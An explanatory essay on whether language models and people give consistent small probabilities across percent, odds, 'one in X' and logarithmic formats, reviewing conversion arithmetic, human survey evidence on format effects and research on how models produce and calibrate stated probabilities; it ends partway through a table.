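# Whether language models give consistent tiny probabilities across percent, odds and log formats

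## Five ways to write a small probability

A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain) that expresses how likely an event is. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, will give one when asked. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) mentions major life events, natural disasters and economic outcomes among the things users want forecasts of.

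The chance of being struck by lightning is small and fairly well known. According to the US National Weather Service, lightning strikes about 270 people a year in the United States. In a population of 330 million, that is a yearly chance of 1 in 1,222,000 per person. Someone could ask a model for this probability in five separate conversations, requesting a different format each time. The right answers would be 0.000082% as a percentage, 0.00000082 as a decimal, "1 in 1,222,000", odds of 1 to 1,221,999, and −6.09 as a base-10 logarithm. All five express the same probability, so the model's answers should agree even if it is badly wrong about lightning. If it overestimates the chance tenfold in percent, it should also overestimate it tenfold in odds.

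People can give very different probabilities for the same event depending on how the question is asked. When researchers asked about the risk of human extinction in two ways, the answers differed by a factor of several hundred thousand. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may be inconsistent too, and we can only find out by testing them.

### Converting between the formats

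Write p for the probability. Then:

- A decimal is p itself, and a percentage is 100 × p.
- "1 in X" means p = 1/X, so X = 1/p.
- The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1 − p). To go back, p = odds/(1 + odds).
- The log probability is log(p). In base 10, p = 10^(log probability).
- The log odds are log(p/(1 − p)). With natural logarithms (base e, about 2.718), p = 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)).

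Log probability and log odds are two versions of the logarithmic format, and near zero they hardly differ. Here are three probabilities in every notation:

| "1 in X" | Decimal | Percent | Odds | Log probability (base 10) | Log odds (base 10) | Log odds (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.05 | 5% | 1 to 19 | −1.30 | −1.28 | −2.94 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −4.00 | −4.00 | −9.21 |
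| 1 in 30 million | 0.000000033 | 0.0000033% | 1 to 29,999,999 | −7.48 | −7.48 | −17.22 |

Odds cause the most confusion, because in everyday English the word covers any sort of chance. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a tutorial for physicians, warns against this usage, but official bodies also use the word this way. The National Weather Service lists its 1 in 1,222,000 under "odds", and the CDC's *Lightning and Your Safety* does the same with "less than one in a million". The National Safety Council's *Odds of Dying* puts the odds of dying from an accidental opioid overdose in 2024 at 1 in 6,657. The Council gets that figure by dividing the US population by the number of deaths, so it is a probability, and the corresponding odds are 1 to 6,656.

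Confusing odds with probability matters quite a lot for common events but hardly at all for rare ones. *Modeling the Risk of Team Sport Injuries* gives an example in which 40 of 200 athletes get hurt. The probability is 0.20 and the odds are 40/160 = 0.25, which a careless reader takes for a 25% chance. For rare events, someone who reads "1 in X" as "1 to X" gets a probability of 1/(X + 1) instead of 1/X, an error of one part in X + 1. At 1 in 20, that turns 5% into 4.8%. At 1 in 30 million, the error is about one part in 30 million, and no estimate of such a risk is nearly that precise. So if a model's "odds" and "1 in X" answers are far apart for a tiny risk, loose use of the word "odds" can't explain the gap.

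Other slips cause much larger errors. Bookmakers usually quote odds against an event, so a very long shot is "30 million to 1". Reading this as odds in favour turns a near-impossibility into a near-certainty. In the "1 in X" format, a bigger X means a smaller risk. To convert a one-year risk of 1 in 6,657 to a lifetime risk, the National Safety Council therefore *divides* 6,657 by a life expectancy of 79 years and gets 1 in 84.

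The base of the logarithm also matters, because a natural logarithm is about 2.3 times its base-10 counterpart. The natural log odds of a 1 in 30 million event are −17.2, and a reader who assumes base 10 will get a probability of about 6 in a billion billion, more than five billion times too small. The reverse mistake, reading the base-10 value of −7.48 as a natural logarithm, gives a probability of roughly 1 in 1,800. A question that asks for "the log probability" without stating the base is therefore close to useless as a test.

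### Why ratios matter near zero

The probabilities 1% and 0.0001% differ by less than one percentage point and would look identical on most charts. But if the event would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths (the probability times the death toll) is 10,000 at 1% and 1 at 0.0001%. A government that spends on prevention in proportion to expected deaths would spend 10,000 times as much in the first case as in the second.

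It makes sense to compare small probabilities by their ratio. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1% and 0.0001% are four orders of magnitude apart. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so when both probabilities are small, a gap of 1 in base-10 log odds is almost exactly one order of magnitude. Log odds also remain useful in the middle of the range and near certainty, where log probabilities do not. In base 10, a 1% chance has log odds of about −2 and a 99% chance about +2, whereas the log probability of 99% is −0.004, barely distinguishable from that of 100%. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, measures disagreement between a model's answers in log odds and points out that the step from 1% to 2% then counts as much as the step from 33% to 50%, since both roughly double the odds.

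Many decisions do not depend on the ratio between two small probabilities. Someone who ignores every risk below 5% when choosing a restaurant can safely treat 1% and 0.0001% alike, because a bad dinner does little harm. But when the possible loss is large enough, the difference between two percentages that both look negligible can decide whether a precaution is worthwhile.

The number of decimal places also limits how small a probability a model can report. Andrews and Sarkar told models to report probabilities to four decimal places, which is ample for their subject, next-day stock returns. The smallest nonzero answer in that format is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, so the correct answer to the lightning question would round to 0.0000.

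### Stated and token probabilities

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. "The model's probability" can therefore mean two things. A stated probability is one the model writes in its answer, such as "about 0.01%". A token probability is one the model assigns to a piece of text, and it can be used to compute a probability for a whole answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) does this by taking the geometric mean over the answer's tokens, so that long answers do not score lower just because they are long.

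In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) argue that it is a category error to treat a token probability as the model's real estimate of how likely an event is. Their example is a biased coin, which we can suppose lands heads 60% of the time (the figure is only for illustration). A model that wants its predictions to be right as often as possible should always answer "heads", so its token probability for "heads" should be close to 1, although the probability of heads is 0.6. Likewise, the best one-word answer to "Will lightning strike me this year?" is always "no", and there is no reason why the token probability of "yes" should settle at 1 in 1,222,000. Wagner and Abend conclude that anyone who wants the probability of an event should have the model report it explicitly. They concede that such reports are often poor, but they consider this a weakness of the model that better training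 could fix, whereas the token probability measures something else.

Kim and Kang's measurements support part of this. They took answers that five open models had given to factual questions and changed only the text before them. The average token score of the same answers rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. A score that changes this much with the surrounding text is hard to interpret as a belief about the world. In the original context, though, token scores separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than the stated probabilities did.

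The comparison of formats should use stated probabilities, because the model has to compose each one as text. It may write "0.000082%" in one conversation and "1 in 1,222,000" in another, and nothing guarantees that the two will match. Token probabilities don't raise this problem, because software reads them off the model and converts them to other formats by arithmetic.

### Forecasting systems and assistants

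A forecasting system starts with a question that has a date and a rule for what counts as a "yes", then gathers evidence and ends with a number. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several copies of a model search the news independently and each produce a probability. A supervising model looks for disagreements among them, runs further searches and combines the results. The developers found that models' forecasts were too close to 50%, so a statistical correction then moves the combined figure further away, and the final number may be one that no model wrote. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) places such systems on a continuum with a single prompt that uses no tools.

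Someone who asks an assistant about a risk in conversation usually gets an answer in an everyday format, and may not get a number at all. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, put simulated patients' questions about words such as "rare" and "common" to four chatbots in March 2025. ChatGPT-4o gave no number in 93.5% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 30.9%, and anxious wording made a number less likely. When the researchers insisted on a single probability, the chatbots' average reading of "rare" was 4.2%. European Commission guidelines for side effects reserve the word for 0.01% to 0.10%, so this average was at least 42 times too high. Newer models may do better, but no formula converts "rare" into a number, so an answer in words still leaves open a range of several orders of magnitude.

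### Calibration and consistency

A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about one in twenty events given a 5% chance should occur. Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, not of a single one. With forecasts of 1 in 10,000, only a few events should be expected in tens of thousands of cases.

A forecaster is consistent between formats if it gives the same probability for the same question in each format, which can be checked without knowing the outcome. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) uses the word differently, calling a model consistent if it picks the same verbal label, such as "very unlikely", each time it sees the same data. Potash and Andrews and Sarkar study coherence, which is agreement between answers to *different* but logically connected questions. A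 model could be consistent or coherent in these senses and still give one probability in percent and a different one in odds.

A model can be perfectly consistent and still be very wrong. If it put the yearly risk of a lightning strike at 5%, "1 in 20", odds of 1 to 19 and a base-10 log of −1.30, its answers would all match but be about 61,000 times too high. Andrews and Sarkar make the same point about coherence with the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150%. Still, among the 15 models they tested, the more coherent ones tended strongly to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.91). It is unclear how far this holds for tiny probabilities. Potash also found that less coherent answers were less accurate, but kept the true probabilities between 10% and 90% and treated any answer below 1% as 1%.

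A model can be calibrated in each format and still be inconsistent between them. The National Safety Council notes that its averages need not describe any particular person, whose risk depends on work and habits. Suppose a model gives everyone the national average risk from lightning when asked in percent, but correctly gives golfers a higher risk and office workers a lower one when asked for "1 in X". Both sets of answers would pass a calibration test, yet they would disagree about nearly everybody.

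For any one person, though, the two answers cannot both be the best estimate on the same information, and the gap between them sets a minimum error. Potash uses this reasoning for coherence, and it applies equally to formats. If a model answers 1% in one format and 1 in a million in another, the answers differ by a factor of 10,000, so at least one must be off by a factor of 100 or more. Both are off by exactly 100 if the true value is 0.01%, halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, and one is off by more if the true value is anywhere else.

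## How people's answers change with the format

The extinction estimates that differed by a factor of several hundred thousand come from a survey that accompanied a forecasting tournament. The researchers changed both the format and the information in the question, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Older experiments, many of them with mental health professionals, changed fewer things at once and found much smaller shifts.

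### The extinction survey

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It brought together experts in fields related to existential risk and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The institute also put some of the questions to 912 college graduates. Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, says the graduates came largely from the UK and the US.

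When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave median answers of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both answers fell between those of the superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and the experts (6% and 3%).

The institute then went back to the same people with another version of the questions. It first showed them ten reference events, which are events of known probability. They included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X". This time the median answers were far lower:

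| Extinction by 2100 | Median in percent | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio | Gap in base-10 log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 | 5.9 |
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 | 5.8 |

In a world of 8 billion people, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. At least one of those two medians must be off by a factor of about 870 or more.

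The graduates' answers differed by a factor of 600,000 depending on the format, which is much larger than most disagreements about the risk itself. The tournament's experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of about eight on AI risk. The institute later brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views on AI risk, and their two camps stood at 25% and 0.1%, a factor of 250.

These are medians, though, so they don't show how far a typical person moved. If opinion is split into two distant clusters, the median can jump from one to the other when only a few people change their answers. I wouldn't rely on the exact ratios, but I think the results show a big shift.

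The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the percent format and 50% in the "1 in X" format, so the ratio hardly changed. The graduates seem to have had a fairly stable sense of how the two risks compared, but much less of a sense of how large either one was.

### Format or reference events?

There are at least two explanations for the drop, and nobody can choose between them from these data.

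People mostly see percentages in everyday matters like rain or elections, where the numbers are rarely tiny. Someone who thinks in whole percentages can't go below 1% without answering zero, and writing 1 in 30 million as a percentage takes five zeros after the decimal point. By contrast, "one in a million" is an ordinary phrase.

The other explanation is the reference events. A list that includes lightning deaths and future presidents shows people very small numbers just before they answer. This may cause anchoring, in which people's answers shift towards a number that the question draws attention to. The list may also teach people something useful, such as how rare a 1 in 300,000 event is. Some respondents may also have reconsidered, since they were answering for the second time.

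To separate the effect of the notation from that of the reference events, researchers could split people into four groups that answer in percent or "1 in X", with or without the reference events. The percent group with reference events would see 50% for the coin, about 0.0003% for lightning and 0.00001% for the presidency. If that group's answers fell as far as the survey's did, the change of notation would explain little of the drop.

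Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The researchers removed the least likely reference events from the list and asked members of the public again. Several respondents gave AI-caused extinction the lowest probability on the list, whatever that was.

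Karger offers two explanations but doesn't know which is right. These people may be badly miscalibrated and, having no estimate of their own for such a risk, pick one from the page. Or they may be choosing the bottom of the list to say that the risk is as low as it goes. I find the second explanation a bit more natural, because someone with no opinion could just as well have picked a number from the middle. In either case, a figure like 1 in 30 million depends heavily on where the list stopped, so it would be a mistake to use it in a cost-benefit calculation as the public's considered estimate.

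The percentages may have the same problem. Karger recalls a journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist, then gave a figure of about 15%. Apparently, someone can say 15% and just mean "low". If many of the graduates used 2% in this way, the percent answers are no closer to a real estimate than the "1 in X" answers.

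Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, gives a reason to suspect that direct questions produce answers that are too high. People usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but they tend to give it too much weight once asked to think about it. That would inflate the 5% and the 2%. The lower answers could also be wrong, since a list full of tiny probabilities could push people's answers too low.

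Reference events don't always lower an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez how likely a person in the United States is to die from a bee or wasp sting, and suggested answers from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million. Karger then mentioned that the chance of dying from lightning is around 1 in 300,000. Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning does, and raised the estimate to 1 in 70,000. The answer Karger had in mind was about 1 in 50,000, so one comparison reduced the error from at least twentyfold to 1.4-fold. This is only one person answering one question, and Karger says that nobody knows whether it would work on average. Rodriguez also had a reason to think stings were more likely to kill than lightning, and it's much less clear how anyone would compare human extinction with lightning.

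### What the answer scale does by itself

A question's answer scale, the range and step size of the answers it allows, can also influence how people respond. Psychologists were studying this long before the tournament, and could do so without reference events.

For *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* (1994), Slovic and Monahan wrote 32 short descriptions of fictional psychiatric patients. Each description combined eight facts, such as whether the patient had assaulted anyone, often got angry or suffered from delusions. For each patient, 191 young adults, most of them students, estimated the probability that the patient would harm someone within three years. They also said whether the patient was dangerous and whether they would force treatment if the patient refused it.

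About half the participants circled a probability on a scale from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. The rest used a scale with finer steps at the bottom: less than 1 in 1,000, 1 in 1,000, 1%, 2%, 5%, then every five points up to 40%, and "greater than 40%". Slovic and Monahan later repeated the experiment with 137 forensic clinicians, mostly psychologists, who had practiced for an average of 12 years. The clinicians saw eight of the 32 patients.

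| | Young adults | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of harm, coarse scale | 44% | 41% |
| Mean probability of harm, fine scale | 12% | 19% |
| Answers of 10% or less, coarse scale | 10.8% | 20.0% |
| Answers of 10% or less, fine scale | 67.7% | 49.3% |
| Patients called dangerous, coarse scale | 37.0% | about 33% |
| Patients called dangerous, fine scale | 30.5% | about 33% |

The fine scale lowered the probabilities a lot in both groups, but the patients stayed in almost the same order. Across patients, the average answers on the two scales correlated at 0.95 among the young adults and 0.99 among the clinicians. The clinicians also called just as many patients dangerous on either scale and were just as willing to force treatment.

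The same number therefore meant quite different things on the two scales. When clinicians rated a patient at 20%, they called that patient dangerous 2% of the time on the coarse scale and 53% of the time on the fine one. A rating of 20% is near the bottom of the coarse scale but past the middle of the fine one.

Slovic and Monahan conclude that people treated the options as a rating scale, as if they were numbered from 1 to 11 or from 1 to 13. A participant who circled 10% for one patient and 20% for another did think the second was more likely to hurt someone, but the percentages themselves meant very little. This fits the extinction survey fairly well, where the relation between AI risk and total risk held even after a change that moved both numbers by more than five orders of magnitude.

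The fine scale also put everything above 40% into a single option, so its lower averages may come partly from the missing options at the top and not only from the extra steps at the bottom. Those averages are approximate, because Slovic and Monahan had to choose a value for the open-ended top category (they used 70%) and counted the two lowest options as zero. The patients were fictional, so there's no true rate of violence to show which scale gave better answers.

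Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, sent questionnaires to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law, and 409 replied. The clinicians read summaries of actual cases and judged how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital. Scales with finer steps among the small probabilities again produced lower estimates. The effect remained when some clinicians were taught how to make such judgments, and when some judged relative frequencies (how many patients out of a group) instead of probabilities.

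Imagining a group of patients can be difficult when the condition is rare. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an attempt to get thousands of probabilities from specialists in cancer of the oesophagus, which is uncommon in the Netherlands. The specialists found it demanding, if not impossible, to picture a hundred patients with one particular set of characteristics. They also had trouble marking probabilities on a plain line labelled 0, 0.5 and 1. When they had to put several estimates on the same line, they seemed to space the marks partly for looks.

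These effects may not all be irrational. Eiser and Hoepfner (1991), in *Accidents, Disease, and the Greenhouse Effect*, asked 146 members of the public to estimate the number of deaths from each of 20 causes, using five answer categories. People gave lower estimates when the categories covered a low range than when they covered a high one. In a second experiment, 106 students estimated the consequences of the greenhouse effect, and higher categories again produced higher estimates. But a high scale for sea-level rise didn't raise the same students' estimates of flooding, nor did a high scale for flooding raise their estimates of sea-level rise.

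Eiser and Hoepfner suggest that people take the categories as a hint about which answers are plausible. This is sensible if you know little about the subject and assume that whoever wrote the question knows more. Respondents in the extinction survey, who were shown lightning deaths and presidential births before being asked about extinction, could have reasoned the same way and inferred that the answer was of a similar size.

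I think the answer scale is the most plausible explanation for the extinction result, but this is an extrapolation from much milder experiments. In those experiments, the fine scale cut the average probability by a factor of 3.7 among the young adults and 2.2 among the clinicians, far less than the factor of 600,000 in the extinction survey. But the smallest number on the fine scale was 1 in 1,000, which limited how low answers could go. The survey's reference events ran from 1 in 2 to at least 1 in 10 million, and the blank after "1 in" had no limit. If people choose a position between "common" and "as rare as it gets" and then read off the number, a scale that covers many orders of magnitude could shift their answers by many orders of magnitude.

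### Writing a number and reading one

In all of these studies, people had to *produce* a number. Other research is about how people react to a number they are given, where the "1 in X" format has a reputation for making risks look bigger.

People tend to judge an event as more likely when its chance is written as "1 in 200" than as "5 in 1,000", although the two are equal. Psychologists call this the 1-in-X effect. In *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*, Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023) tested whether the effect changes choices about real money. In four online studies with 1,039 participants, each person received £1 and chose between a small certain loss and a lottery with a 5% chance of losing the whole pound. When the certain loss was 5 pence, the two options were worth the same on average. Fewer people took the lottery when they read that the chance of losing was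 "1 in 20" than when they read "5 in 100".

The effect persisted when the certain loss rose to 6 pence, which made the lottery the better deal on average, but disappeared at 7 pence. So the wording can change a close decision, but a moderately better offer was enough to outweigh it.

Pighin and colleagues also point to a well-known bias in the opposite direction. When people can win by drawing a red jelly bean, they tend to prefer a tray with 30 red beans out of 100 to one with 3 out of 10. The larger numbers make the same chance look better. Researchers haven't worked out when one bias outweighs the other.

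The reason "1 in X" has this effect is also unclear. Savadori and Pighin, in *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication*, ran ten preregistered experiments to compare two explanations. They found no support for the first, that a single victim arouses more empathy. They favour the second, that "1 in 50" brings examples to mind more easily than "20 in 1,000" does. Participants said "1 in 50" was easier to picture and to find examples for, but they were no faster at coming up with an example, and telling them to visualise a group of people didn't change the effect. So the evidence for this explanation is mostly people's own reports of what felt easy.

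The 1-in-X effect may be compatible with the extinction survey, even though "1 in X" makes risks look bigger and people gave such small risks in that format. Suppose someone has a vague feeling that a risk is small and looks for a number that feels equally small. If probabilities feel larger as "1 in X" than as percentages, this person has to write a smaller probability in "1 in X" to match the feeling.

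Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor found a similar pattern among clinicians. The clinicians gave lower estimates on frequency scales than on probability scales, but for any given estimate, they judged the patient to be a higher risk if the number came from a frequency scale. The researchers attribute this to the more frightening images that frequencies evoke, since "10 out of 100 patients" calls to mind ten violent people. Still, an effect that disappears when a guaranteed loss rises from 6 to 7 pence is unlikely to explain much of a 600,000-fold gap.

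### Would experts do better?

The graduates in the survey were not specialists, and there are good reasons to expect specialists' answers to vary less with the format. Most of the tournament's experts had already thought about these risks and formed opinions, so the way a question is asked should influence them less. Superforecasters are used to working with probabilities, so they should more easily see that 0.1% and 1 in 1,000 are the same.

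Some evidence also suggests that small differences between good forecasters' numbers carry information. *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It*, from the Early Warning Project, discusses a four-year experiment in geopolitical forecasting. Limiting forecasters to a few broad categories made them less accurate, most of all for very rare events. If their small probabilities had been arbitrary, rounding them off should not have made the forecasts less accurate.

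Those forecasters could learn from their mistakes because the events they predicted would soon happen or fail to happen. Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe existential risk as a field where feedback on accuracy is slow.

The scale clearly affected clinicians' answers too, despite their decade or so of experience with this kind of risk. Slovic and Monahan describe the effect as almost as large among clinicians as among the young adults, which slightly overstates it. Measured in log odds, the clinicians' shift was about 60% of the young adults', and the two groups didn't judge the same set of patients.

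Even if the superforecasters' answers moved only half as far as the public's on a logarithmic scale, their 0.38% for AI-caused extinction would become about 1 in 200,000. Karger thinks the survey should make people hesitate to rely on the specialists' numbers, because the public started out with roughly the same ones. I think that's fair, although two groups can give similar percentages for different reasons, and one may hold them more firmly than the other.

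The obvious test is to give superforecasters and experts the reference events and ask them to answer in the form "1 in X". Karger told Rodriguez and Harris in September 2024 that the institute had not done this but might later.

In 2023, Morris set out a plan to test whether top forecasters judge tiny probabilities consistently, and whether their judgments are accurate in simulated worlds where the right answer is known. One method under consideration was to ask whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning, before asking for a number. By the time of the interview, Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on how people forecast events of low and moderate probability. Karger said that some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others, but this might not hold up because only a few hundred people's forecasts had been collected.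 No results from the project seem to have been published as of December 2026.

Such experiments have to use events whose probabilities are known, like deaths from lightning or falling fridges. Karger admits that going from these to extinction, which has no past frequency, is a big leap, and suggests doing it in stages, for example by asking how likely a random person will be to die from lightning 50 years from now. Past data help answer that question but aren't enough to settle it.

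## How a model produces a stated probability

A language model writes a probability one token at a time, and its training affects which digits it produces. The clinicians in Slovic and Monahan's experiments instead circled a printed number. Models also often reuse the same few numbers, which does fairly little harm near 95% but could change an answer tenfold near zero.

### From the question to the digits

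Software picks each token using the probabilities the model assigns. When a setting called temperature is zero, it picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures it picks at random, choosing more likely tokens more often, so the same question can produce different numbers. The software then adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

A model asked for a person's annual risk from lightning may write "0.000082%" immediately or reason first. If it reasons first, it might recall how many people lightning strikes each year in the United States and divide by the population. The digits in its answer then largely follow from the arithmetic and from earlier choices, such as whether to count everyone struck or only those killed.

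Models also split numbers into tokens differently. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) shows that the number 100 takes three tokens in Qwen and Gemma but one in Llama-3. An extra zero token after the decimal point makes a probability ten times smaller when each digit is a separate token, but where one token can hold "000", a single token can change the probability by a factor of a thousand.

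The format also determines when the model settles the order of magnitude. In a decimal such as 0.00000082, the model writes the zeros first, so it sets the order of magnitude before it writes any other digit. In "1 in 1.2 million", it writes the leading digits first and sets the order of magnitude at the end, with the word "million". An error in the zeros or in that last word changes the probability far more than an error in the other digits.

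### How training shapes the numbers

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, where small digits are more common than large ones. Under Benford's law, a pattern found in many kinds of data, about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found a similar skew in a 22.4-terabyte training collection. They then gave six open models arithmetic problems whose answers contained every digit equally often. The digit 1 still often made up more than 12% of the digits Mistral-7B wrote, instead of 10%. When a model made a mistake, the first wrong digit was even more likely to be small.

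A bias towards small digits would lower a probability written as a percentage but raise one written as "1 in N". For example, a risk of 0.005% is the same as 1 in 20,000. If the first nonzero digit changed to 1 in both formats, the percentage would become 0.001%, a fifth of the correct value, and the odds would become 1 in 10,000, twice the correct value. The two answers would then differ tenfold. The bias that Shao and colleagues measured is much milder, and they measured it on arithmetic, not on estimates of risk.

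Later training changes the numbers again. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of helpful answers, then usually reward it for answers that score well. Wagner and Abend point out that the reward goes to individual answers rather than to a distribution of them, so it favours putting all the probability on the best-scoring answer. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model from moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

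The scores often come from a reward model, a second program that imitates human preferences. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every reward model it tested gave higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, even when the researchers had attached the confidence numbers at random. The effect on estimates of rare events is unclear, because rewarding answers that sound sure would push the estimate towards 0%, while rewarding big numbers would push it up.

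### What happens inside the model

A model's stated probability could be a quick readout of how easily it produced the answer, or the result of a separate assessment. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence inside Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence, without reasoning in between.

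The researchers found a signal of confidence at the line break right after the answer, before the model had to give a rating. When they copied the internal activity at that line break from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activity at the line break explained 38%. The rating therefore seems to draw on an assessment of the answer that token probabilities mostly don't reflect. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons before answering, similar information was also spread across the reasoning.

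A model's middle and late layers can distort the probability it states. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, studied two small models with 3 billion parameters each and traced inflated confidence to a few components in these layers that act just before the model writes the number. Adjusting ten of these components in Qwen2.5-3B cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.492 to 0.111 on one set of questions. Shao and colleagues found that the preference for small digits appears mainly in the last layers.

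In both confidence experiments, the model rated an answer it had already given. When a model answers a question about lightning with a probability, it has no earlier answer to rate. It may use the same mechanism in that case, but these experiments can't show whether it does.

### Why the stated number need not match a token probability

Suppose a model writes "1%" and the token "1" had a probability of 0.9. The 0.9 is the chance that the model would write that digit, not the chance that the event will happen or that the model is right. After a page of correct arithmetic, the digits a model writes for a one-in-a-million risk can all have token probabilities close to 1.

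Counting a model's answers over many runs doesn't recover the probability it states. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compared ten ways of getting a distribution from a model. In eight of them, the model gave one random draw at a time, and the draws missed the target by 0.43 to 0.52 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. In the other two, the model described the distribution, either as a list of examples or as probabilities, and missed by 0.03. A model could therefore state a risk correctly and still get it badly wrong when simulating the event many times.

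Researchers also have to decide which token probability to read. Kim and Kang, whose token scores rose sharply when only the preceding text changed, tested whether this choice affects comparisons with stated confidence. Across 20 combinations of model and question set, they kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed. For both scores, they calculated how often a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Stated confidence averaged 0.702. The token score averaged 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer.

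Stated confidence therefore looks better in one comparison and worse in the other, even though the model's answers are identical. With this measure, the winner changed in 8 of the 20 combinations by a margin that noise is unlikely to explain. Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt. Asking for a short answer, without mentioning confidence, was enough to erase the average advantage of stated confidence.

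On trivia questions, models' stated confidence was 0.114 higher for the reference spelling of a correct answer than for another accepted spelling. Across all question sets, it was only 0.056 higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong one. The main tests used open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning, so larger reasoning models may do better.

If a model's percent and "1 in X" answers disagree, no single token probability can settle which is right, because the result could depend on the prompt used to measure it.

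### A handful of favoured values

A scale from 0 to 100 has 101 whole numbers, but models use only a few of them. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six main models to answer more than 3,000 questions and rate their confidence in each answer. The questions came from MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

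| Model | Commonest value | Share of answers | Share of the three commonest values | Different values used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 |

These numbers overstated the models' accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 79% of the time when it wrote 100, and GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time when it wrote 95.

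Dai and Wang asked whether another scale would make the ratings more informative. Their main measure, meta-d′, comes from psychology and describes how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The calculation starts with a cut-off, such as 90% of the way up the scale, and the shares of right and wrong answers rated above it. Each share is converted to a position on a bell curve, and the position for wrong answers is subtracted from the position for right ones. If 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones are above the cut-off, the result is about 1. If the shares are equal, the result is 0, because confidence is then unrelated to correctness.

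They also divide meta-d′ by d′, a measure of how much information about correctness was available to begin with. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings captured all of it:

| Model | 0–20 | 0–100 | 60–100 | 3–38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
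| Qwen3-235B | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

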